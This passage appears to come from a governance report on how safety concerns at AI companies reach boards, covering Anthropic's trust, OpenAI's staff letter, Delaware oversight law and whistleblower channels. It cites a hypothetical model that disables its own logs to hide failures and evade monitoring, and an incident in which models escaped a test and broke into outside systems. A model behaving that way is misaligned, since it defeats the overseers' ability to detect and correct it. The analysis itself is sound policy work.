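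Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Musk has shares with extra votes at SpaceX, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. A Meta director who took up a tester's concern against Zuckerberg's wishes would depend on Zuckerberg's votes to stay on the board. In October 2026, Meta announced that it would issue new shares without votes. A shareholder soon challenged the plan in court, arguing that it would preserve Zuckerberg's control, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half the votes, though neither runs the company any more.

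Anthropic's arrangement is the newest and most complicated. The company listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders own only about 10% of it, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but they jointly control one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The founders normally decide by majority how to vote this share, so Dario Amodei has one vote in seven. If they cannot agree, its votes are generally split in the same proportions as ordinary shareholders' votes. The Legal 500 found that Anthropic added the special share to its share-offering document after the first draft.

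Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Their shares generally carry no votes, but the two companies could still influence Anthropic as suppliers, because it has promised to buy huge amounts of computing power from them.

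### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company's board chose the first five in 2023, after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Paul Christiano, one of the original five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The trust's power comes from another special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic phased this power in. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post, examined the company's charter before the listing. Under that charter, the last phase was due by May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.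 But the directors it elects are a majority, so they could do so if they all agreed.

Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and executives. In an online discussion before the listing, an Anthropic employee said that the company consulted the trust on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that trustees received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company moved ahead with a release. The trustees would therefore have had a chance to ask about the tester's log gaps before the release, provided the report described them as more than "minor logging gaps". Anthropic's description of the trust mentions no way for a tester to take a concern directly to the trustees.

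Critics have long doubted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The company acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the company for not publishing the details, which left outsiders unable to tell how large a majority was needed. Other critics suspected that trustees simply accepted the directors executives suggested.

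The Anthropic employee called it "simply false" that executives controlled board appointments, since only the trust could fill its seats. The employee trusted the current leaders but wanted a binding safeguard in case the company later put shareholders first. They saw the trust as a backstop, not a day-to-day manager. A critic replied that the trust could easily have formal power but little influence in practice. Both could be right, because trustees who always follow executives' advice still have the power to reject it.

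The share-offering documents address part of the criticism. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and staff together can overrule the trust. Staff other than the founders have special voting shares for this and a few other matters, allocated almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This makes it harder for outside investors to weaken the trust, but it also gives formal votes to the sort of alliance that brought Altman back. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei over a safety concern, the other founders and sympathetic staff might be able to override the trust. Staff could also refuse to back the founders, though a tester hired last year would have little say compared with an early employee who had pledged many shares.

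Thezvi thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Drug companies have experience with unexpected test results, but neither man has Christiano's ability to interpret a finding about a model without help.

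### The letter that brought Altman back

The directors dismissed Altman on a Friday. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire him and Brockman to lead a new AI team. That day, OpenAI staff published a letter demanding that the directors resign and that both men return. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. About 500 people signed at first, and eventually more than 700 of the roughly 770 staff did. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised to match their OpenAI pay.

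The staff also had an unusual amount of money at stake that week. OpenAI had been arranging for investors led by Thrive Capital to buy staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the company's valuation early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft also had influence through its investment and its offer to staff. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with valuable equity, so the letter was not the only reason for Altman's return.

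Money alone does not explain the letter very well. According to the OpenAI researcher quoted earlier, the staff had roughly doubled every year, so about 385 of the 770 would have been there for less than a year and owned few shares they could sell. If 95% of staff signed, about 39 did not, and even if all 39 were newcomers, about 90% of newcomers signed. However, newcomers had unvested shares that had become much more valuable since they joined, and they would have hoped to eventually sell them.

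Many signatories were clearly loyal to Altman, but some had serious doubts about him. Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots against him, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, both signed, so a signature did not necessarily show confidence in Altman's honesty.

A safety-minded employee could also have signed because they feared the alternative was worse. If most of the researchers had moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building the same technology at a larger company, without a nonprofit board that could stop them. The directors had given almost no evidence for their decision, so staff could not weigh a specific danger against the collapse of the company. An employee might therefore have signed to preserve the board's power over AI while demanding that the current directors resign.

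Social pressure probably added many signatures. Business Insider reported the following month that staff had little desire to work for Microsoft, and that long-serving employees with a lot of money at stake had drafted the letter and called colleagues late at night to ask them to sign. Someone who refused after 600 colleagues had signed would have stood out and gained nothing.

Fear that OpenAI would fall apart best explains why both admirers and critics of Altman signed the same letter. They feared losing money, colleagues and a mission they believed in, but the signatures don't show which mattered most to each person. Whatever their motives, the bargaining power that staff exercised through the letter helped Altman defeat directors who had tried to act on colleagues' complaints about him.

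### Researchers press for caution in 2026

In July 2026, AI staff used their influence to urge caution. Their petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and 1,224 by the next day, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

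The petition did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps explain why people who disagreed about slowing down signed it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer, a signatory at Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Staff who signed were voicing a safety concern, but they were hardly dissenting, because many of their leaders agreed with them.

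The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was more confrontational. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Irish Times reported that the coalition aimed to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who were thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed. Much of that leverage came from being able to leave. Hirschman had argued that voice is stronger when a threat of exit backs it.

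Collective action could reduce the risk to each person. If a company would dismiss one tester who refused to work on an unsafe release but could not do without 50, the 50 are safer acting together. They still have to trust one another, because the first few to refuse would risk dismissal if the rest changed their minds. There is no public record of the coalition making a company change a release.

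By October, researchers could point to changes in OpenAI's political activity. Curi reported that Brockman had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI had also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Staff told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

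An OpenAI spokesperson instead said that the company's policy positions followed from what it saw in its own technology. Public hostility to AI and a series of security incidents had also made some regulation look inevitable, which gave executives a reason to help shape it whatever their researchers thought. The timing fits all these explanations. Brockman's decision is the strongest evidence of staff influence, since researchers had criticised that particular group.

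These successes also came from a small number of people. A company might lose months of progress if a famous researcher left, but it could replace many testers fairly quickly. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the day before Curi's article appeared, so public prominence did not protect their jobs. All the changes concerned politics, and none required OpenAI to delay a model it wanted to sell.

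### Who heard the pressure

The executives heard the concern. In an employee meeting that September, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to The Irish Times. Altman and Amodei are directors as well as chief executives, so in a narrow sense the concern had reached two boards. But a board exists partly to check its chief executive, so it matters whether the independent directors heard from staff too.

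There is very little public evidence that staff took their concerns to their companies' boards. *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the US government. The campaign over Brockman's donations concerned a decision he could make himself. The best-documented contact is Mikita Balesni's conversation with an OpenAI board member about keeping models' reasoning readable. Balesni later lost his job, for reasons that remain in dispute. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's trustees discussed Coxon's resignation with staff.

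In late November, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that they feared unreleased models. They may also have told their boards, but the Axios story does not establish that any director had heard their concerns.

The events of 2026 suggest that owning shares does not silence everyone. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon two months before Anthropic's listing, when a damaging story could have cost him and his colleagues a great deal. Mills's sources at Anthropic spoke just days after the listing, when they could not yet sell most of their shares. But only a handful of people spoke under their own names, and Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees. Equity may have kept many others quiet, or they may have disagreed with those who spoke.

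### What a stock market listing changes

SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic in November. OpenAI could follow as early as 2027, according to The Paypers. A listed company has to publish regular accounts and tell investors about risks that could matter to them. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reported that Anthropic's offering document had about 94 pages on risks, including a disaster too costly to insure and models acting in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways".

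This could help a tester whose finding contradicts something the company has told investors, because its lawyers then have a reason to take the matter to directors even when her manager would rather not. But a warning as broad as Anthropic's already covers a finding that a model switches off its own log, so the company could publish the same warning every year without mentioning her finding. Lawyers may also advise staff to write less down, because a shareholder who sues could obtain their memos. Thezvi thinks Anthropic played down in the document the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound more like a normal company.

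New shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders or remove the trust's directors. Anthropic has also warned them that its public mission may conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. But they can sell their shares, and a falling price would make staff poorer and make it harder for the company to raise money. Anthropic's spending commitments may put even more pressure on its directors. The Tech Portal reported that the company had agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with almost $70 billion due within a year, and had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. On that scale, a two-week delay in selling new models would hardly matter, but a long pause might.

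A listing also lets staff sell shares without waiting for the company to arrange a sale. Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell everything, with some earlier release dates, while the founders and the largest holders must wait up to a year. Until about mid-May 2027, a rising share price would therefore increase the value of many employees' holdings before they could sell most of their shares. The two predictions about equity differ under these conditions, and Anthropic could test them by checking how many concerns its staff raised as the price moved.

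Google's history suggests that the freedom to sell shares does not by itself determine how a company responds to dissent. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2024, it dismissed about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google's shares have traded publicly since 2004, so staff could sell theirs in both years. The comparison is imperfect because the later protesters had occupied offices, but Google also had less trouble finding engineers by then.

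Insider-trading law bars employees of a listed company from trading on important information that the public lacks. A tester who learns that an unreleased model conceals its failures might have to hold her shares until the company fixes or discloses the problem, which would give her a financial reason to press it to do so. A colleague who hopes to sell shares soon would have a reason not to ask what she found, because knowing might prevent the sale.

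## What directors are legally bound to find out

Shareholders who cannot outvote a company's founders can still sue its directors for failing to find out about a danger. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of about two-thirds of America's 500 largest companies, hold directors to an oversight duty. Directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them important information about the company, and they must respond to its warnings. This duty is the closest company law comes to requiring that a concern like the tester's can reach the board.

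### Two ways to breach the duty

Lawyers usually call these suits Caremark claims, after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million following a federal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued its directors for not preventing this. In 1996 the Delaware judge William Allen approved a modest settlement because he thought the claim was weak. But he wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system, and that a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight could make them liable.

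The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in Stone v. Ritter (2006). The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in penalties because its staff had not reported suspicious transactions. Its directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though staff had not used it properly. The court said directors breach their duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it and so miss or ignore its warnings.

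Directors breach their oversight duty only if they act in bad faith, meaning they know they are not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough, as the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn (2026) explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. A breach is therefore very hard to prove, but expensive for a director if proven. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) points out that company charters routinely free directors from paying damages for carelessness. Charters cannot do this for a breach of the oversight duty, because the Delaware Supreme Court treats it as disloyalty.

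### The listeria tests at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, so contamination could have ended the business. According to StudyBuddy Pro's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the company had five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten more in 2014. Managers received the results. VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill* recounts that a shareholder who later obtained the minutes of the 2014 board meetings said they never mentioned listeria. The directors first discussed the problem in February 2015, two days after the company began a limited recall.

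Three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to Justia. The shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued, and a lower court dismissed his claim. Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had safety manuals and regular inspections, and that managers reported to the board on operations.

The Delaware Supreme Court revived the suit in 2019. According to a summary of the ruling by Marchand's lawyers at Chimicles Schwartz Kriner & Donaldson-Smith, Blue Bell had no board committee on food safety, no process for the full board to discuss it, and no rule about when managers had to tell directors about a food safety report. The manuals and inspections were management's system, and the board needed its own system for a "mission critical" risk. The court also noted that managers had given directors some favourable news about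 food safety but had not passed on the bad results.

Blue Bell's staff had noticed the problem and raised it, but managers had not passed it on. The directors could not rely on their ignorance because, according to Marchand, they had made no effort to find out.

That ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the court assumed that Marchand's allegations were true. The trial began in February 2026 and ended in late March. Afterwards, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still predicted that the directors would win, although their testimony about the reporting system had "raised the court's eyebrows". The judge appears not to have ruled yet.

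### Boeing's directors, sued twice

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Some people at Boeing had seen signs of trouble before the crashes. In a 2012 simulator test, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the planes, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production and wrote that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane. Pierson was worried about exhausted workers and manufacturing mistakes, not the software, so a halt might not have prevented the crashes.

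According to the shareholders who sued, Boeing's directors saw none of the warnings that management had. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss it regularly and did not require managers to report on it. After the first crash, the chief executive assured the directors that the plane was safe. They first met to discuss the crash more than three weeks after it happened, on an optional phone call.

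In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the suit proceed on two grounds. The plaintiffs alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash, and that it then treated the crash as a public relations problem rather than a warning. Zurn inferred that directors knew they had fallen short, partly because one of them, David Calhoun, had falsely told reporters that the board met very quickly after the crash and considered grounding the fleet. The parties settled two months later, so no court decided whether the directors had breached their duty. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to create a safety committee of independent directors and to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

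In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts for a rivet repair and had not put them back. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening door plugs, and nobody recorded the removal. Shareholders sued again, arguing that the board had ignored dozens of red flags, including reports about inexperienced staff, poor record-keeping and repeated repairs.

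Zurn dismissed this suit in August 2026. The complaint contained 95 pages of allegations about routine reports to the board, which she took as evidence that the directors were doing their job. The reports described general risks and managers' responses to them, but did not warn of continuing legal violations or a specific disaster. In a memo on the ruling, the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) stressed that a red flag must be "sufficiently similar" to the harm that follows. The board had also agreed to slow production for safety, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026).

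The decision is fair to directors who receive many reports of problems and act on some of them. But the board had heard about inexperience, missing records and repair work, all of which contributed to the blowout. Yim, Cohen and colleagues suggest in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the ruling may limit future claims.

It also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer vague board papers. If the model later conceals an attack in the way the tester found, directors who read the full finding about the log gaps will have a much bigger legal problem than if they had read only the general warning that "models may sometimes evade monitoring".

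### The duty of executives

Until 2023, the main oversight cases concerned directors. In January 2023, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a claim against the former head of human resources at McDonald's, whom shareholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment at the company and committing it himself. In a decision summarised on CLS Blue Sky Blog, the judge reasoned that directors depend on officers, the company's senior executives, for most of their information. Officers therefore also have a duty of oversight within their own areas and must report serious warnings upwards. The court later dismissed the case because the board had tried to fix the company's culture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026).

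Directors who never learned of a danger may have a good defence that is not available to the executive who kept it from them. An executive who reads the tester's memo and deliberately gives the board only "Logging reliability 99.25%" could be in breach, but not if he honestly thought the log gaps were trivial. The decision does not obviously extend to the middle managers who shortened the memo before it reached him.

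### Is model safety "mission critical"?

Delaware's courts have not given a clear test for what counts as mission critical, according to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*. Judging by the decided cases, the label fits best when a company has one main business and breaking the law could stop it from operating. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble Blue Bell in this respect, since nearly everything they sell depends on their models. The argument is weaker for Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which have other large businesses.

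Clovis Oncology, a drug company, may be a closer comparison for AI companies than an ice cream maker. It had no product on the market and depended heavily on one experimental cancer drug. Shareholders alleged that directors ignored signs that managers were overstating the drug's trial results, and in 2019 a judge let their claim proceed. An AI company that exaggerated its flagship model's safety results to regulators would be in a similar position.

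Model safety could be mission critical and still fall largely outside the duty, because judges distinguish business risk from compliance with the law. Hackers used SolarWinds software to get into American government agencies in 2020, and the company's shareholders sued its directors. The judge dismissed the suit in 2022. He observed, in a passage that Zurn quotes, that no Delaware case had made directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, although he could imagine one doing so in extreme circumstances.

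Human extinction ought to qualify as extreme, but nobody could enforce the duty afterward. Directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so even in a lesser catastrophe, harm to outsiders counts mainly through the damage it does to the company. If no law forbids a release, directors who hear the tester's whole case and approve the release anyway have probably made a business decision that a court will not second-guess.

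### What the AI safety laws change

New laws have made part of this risk a matter of legal compliance. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not mislead the public about those risks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and regulators gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026.

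Suppose a company's framework promises a two-week test before each major release, and executives want to cut it to five days. Two years ago that was a business decision, but now it could break Californian law. Directors may not choose to pay the fine, which is up to $1 million per violation, even if the full test would cost $50 million in lost sales. Under a 2011 ruling about the coal company Massey Energy, which Zurn cites, directors are disloyal if they knowingly break the law to make a profit, however large the profit.

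Companies write their own frameworks, however, so they can limit what they might breach by promising less. Directors also have some protection when it is unclear whether a law applies. In October 2026, a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against directors of the biotechnology company Illumina, who had completed a merger despite a European order to wait. The European Commission had no jurisdiction, it turned out, and the board had taken extensive legal advice, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026). AI companies' directors could make the same argument about a new rule if their lawyers honestly doubted that it applied.

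### Public benefit corporations and Texas

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in its charter. A director can therefore vote to delay a model for the public's sake without arguing that the delay will eventually benefit shareholders financially.

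The law permits such a vote but does little to compel it. Members of the public cannot sue over how directors strike the balance, and courts accept almost any informed decision by directors with no personal interest in it. Shareholders can sue only if they own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, at least $2 million worth when that is less. At a valuation of $2 trillion, Anthropic's listing cut the required stake from $40 billion to $2 million.

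OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California hold its directors to a stricter rule. When deciding safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. A director who heard the tester's concern could not properly reply that a delay would cost too much. The attorneys general are also better placed than most shareholders to enforce this rule, since the Foundation that controls the company is a charity with no shareholders of its own.

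It is less clear whether a public purpose widens the oversight duty itself. A board whose charter commits it to safe AI can hardly describe safety as an ordinary business risk, and directors who made no effort to learn about it would seem to be neglecting their job. But under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to the people the purpose is meant to benefit, and the oversight cases have mostly concerned breaches of the law.

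OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are Delaware companies, while SpaceX reincorporated in Texas in 2024. Bloomberg Law reports that shareholders must show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law to hold a director liable in Texas. This may differ little from Delaware in practice, because Delaware's judges also presume that directors act in good faith. Texas's limits on who may sue could matter more. A listed Texas company can require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they sue on its behalf, which would be $30 billion of stock at a company worth $1 trillion.

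### How much directors have to fear

Few oversight suits get far. Shareholders bring them on the company's behalf, so they must usually first show that at least half the directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. They have to show this largely from internal documents, and a 2025 Delaware law narrowed what they can normally demand to formal records such as minutes and board papers. Those records would not include a tester's unanswered email unless somebody had given it to the board.

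The suits that survive can be expensive. Meta's directors went to trial in July 2025 over the company's handling of users' data. Shareholders had sought $8 billion, and the directors settled on the second day, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* (2026), for $190 million. Directors of the drug distributor Cencora settled a suit over suspicious opioid shipments for $111 million. Insurers often pay much of such a settlement, but directors may still have to answer questions under oath about what they chose not to read.

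People harmed by a model cannot bring such a suit, and any money goes to the company. A few others besides shareholders can pursue these claims. A committee of Blue Bell's board investigated the outbreak and took over Marchand's claims for a time. In September 2025, a Delaware judge let the administrator of a bankrupt company's assets pursue oversight claims against two former directors (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2025, *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call*).

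A more serious worry is that directors will respond only with paperwork. Wachtell Lipton recommends an oversight effort that is "appropriately documented", and a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance also stresses the value of recording how the board investigated and followed up warnings. A company could produce all these records and still release models exactly as before, leaving its formal oversight decoupled from its practice.

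Boeing's history suggests that some of the paperwork changed what directors did. Its new safety committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. After the door plug blew off, the committee met within a day, met twice more within a week, and inspected the factory within two weeks. In 2018, after a crash killed 189 people, the full board waited more than three weeks to hold a phone call, and attendance was optional. The new committee did not prevent the blowout, but with it in place, a warning from the factory would have been much more likely to reach someone who wanted to hear it.

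### Applying the duty to AI companies

Much recent legal writing on AI and the oversight duty concerns companies that use AI rather than those that build it. Oxford Law Blogs (2026), for example, discusses boards that rely on opaque AI systems to monitor their companies. The shareholder suit over Meta's planned non-voting shares concerns Mark Zuckerberg's control of the company, not the safety of its models.

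The Hugging Face attack helps show how the duty would apply to a developer. The messages that staff saw in May were a specific warning, but directors may never have heard of them. The executives who answered the two employees' emails face a greater risk of liability, though a shareholder would still have to show that they acted in bad faith rather than simply misjudged a business risk. The claim would be much stronger if OpenAI's published framework had promised the missing monitoring.

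Directors would find it harder to defend their conduct after a second attack of the same kind. Every frontier AI company's board now has reason to know that models can escape a test and break into other organisations' systems, so a new report of models getting online without permission would closely resemble a disaster that has already happened.

Fan and Nguyen (2025) go further in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, proposing that company law require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. Directors who never set one up would then be breaking the law, and a shareholder would not need to argue that safety was mission critical. The requirement would change little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have such committees, unless it also covered who sits on them and which test results they must see.

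## Reporting channels that go around management

A board's safety committee can only act on concerns that reach it. A bypass channel lets a concern reach directors without passing through the managers it is about. Leopold Aschenbrenner improvised one when he sent his security memo to OpenAI directors. A formal channel should let a tester reach directors without knowing one personally or getting a warning from human resources afterwards.

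Even a channel that catches few concerns can make a large difference. In the earlier example, four managers who each forwarded 70% of concerns let about 24% through. If a separate channel independently catches 20% of all concerns, it delivers a fifth of the 76% that managers lose, which raises the total to 39%. The channel helps most with the awkward concerns. When each manager forwarded only 45% of these, 2 out of 50 reached the executives, and the same channel would raise that to about 12. This optimistically assumes that staff use the channel as readily for a vague suspicion as for a failed test.

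### What makes a good channel

A report should go to someone who doesn't work for the people it criticises. Those people should not be able to stop or rewrite it, or to read it before someone has secured the evidence. If a tester complains about her manager to the manager's boss, who also wants to release the model, she has bypassed only one level of management.

The channel should also protect the reporter's identity, which can be hard. If only four people ran the test, their manager can probably guess who wrote about the log gaps, even if the software records no names. The reporter also needs an answer, because someone who hears nothing for three months will reasonably conclude that nobody read the report. A system that lets an investigator exchange messages with an anonymous reporter helps with both problems, since the investigator can ask for the test logs without asking who sent the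 report.

Finally, directors need to see what the report describes. They would learn no more about a deceptive model from a quarterly table that lists "11 safety reports received, 9 closed" than they did from the 99.25% figure.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI has run an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and intentional breaches of the company's AI safety policies. A safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society.

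When staff report misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, OpenAI's policy sets no deadline and mentions no conflict check. The Compliance team, which runs the Integrity Line, reviews the concern with experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it, or refer it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". Compliance tells the person who raised the concern when the review has ended.

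The tester's wording could therefore change how OpenAI handles her report. If she writes that a model may be hiding its failures, she has raised a safety concern and may wait indefinitely for a reply. But she should hear back within a month if she writes that her manager deliberately skipped a test that company policy required, because that is a report of misconduct.

The Integrity Line protects reporters' identities fairly well. OpenAI says it cannot see metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and that Compliance can exchange messages with the reporter through the system. But Compliance is part of the company, and the experts it consults about the log gaps may include people who want the model released. Directors hear about the gaps only if Compliance decides they should.

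OpenAI's reason for this design is that judging a safety concern takes a lot of context, so staff usually do best to raise it in ordinary research and product discussions. That is true of most concerns. Under the policy, staff who disagree with a decision are also asked to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If so, OpenAI's view is that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. But NASA's managers would probably have judged that they met all these standards the night before Challenger's launch.

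The older version was firmer in some respects. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) described a process for escalating certain categories of concern directly to the board's Audit Committee, and it banned staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters. Under the 2026 policy, OpenAI "may" notify the Audit Committee of serious allegations of misconduct, and the policy's main text does not repeat the ban.

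The 2026 policy also lists "using non-approved communication channels" as misconduct. The rule does not name Signal, but it predates the dispute over the app, which gives some support to OpenAI's account of the October 2026 dismissals. An employee who contacts a director through a private messaging app may also break this rule.

### Anthropic and the other companies

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI describes it as a way to report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Employees, directors and, apparently, outside research partners can report anonymously through NAVEX, a firm that runs reporting systems for employers. Reports normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive.

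Before Anthropic published the policy, one of its employees explained in an online discussion that anyone who did not trust this officer could report to the board instead. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, handled such reports for the board at the time. This option would have helped someone with a complaint about the officer much more than someone with a complaint about the chief executive.

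The tester's log gaps might not qualify at all, because a model can hide its failures without anyone at Anthropic breaching the policy.

Drew writes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's revision followed similar steps by Anthropic and could put pressure on other companies. There is little sign of this so far. For Google, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), which compares what AI companies have published, cites the company's general code of conduct. Meta and SpaceX do not appear to have published a channel designed for concerns about models.

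The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed American companies to give employees a way to complain anonymously about accounting to the board's audit committee, without going through management. A bookkeeper at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic who suspects false accounts therefore has a legal route to directors, but the act provides no such route for someone who suspects that a model is deceptive.

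### What California's law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to give certain employees a reasonable way to report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

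The law refers to sharing "the disclosures and responses", so a table of totals would probably not be enough, though the law does not specify whether a summary would be. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, but the law does not forbid the company from doing so. The exception also does not address managers below the rank of officer.

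Quarterly reports may come too late. In the invented example, the company plans to release the model in nine days. If directors receive reports every 91 days and the tester files hers at a random time, they have only about a one in ten chance of seeing it before the release. Quarterly reporting is only the legal minimum, so a company could send urgent reports to directors the same day.

The process covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester probably qualifies, but a researcher like Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not. An engineer who happened to notice models exchanging messages might not either. An older state law still protects employees outside this group if they report legal violations.

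The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Staff can also report breaches of the act itself. To use the anonymous process, the tester need only believe in good faith that her information shows such a danger or breach. But the act protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief, and three gaps in 400 runs may not provide it.

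That protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. The provision does not list directors, journalists or outside assessors, though a court might decide that a director has authority over every employee.

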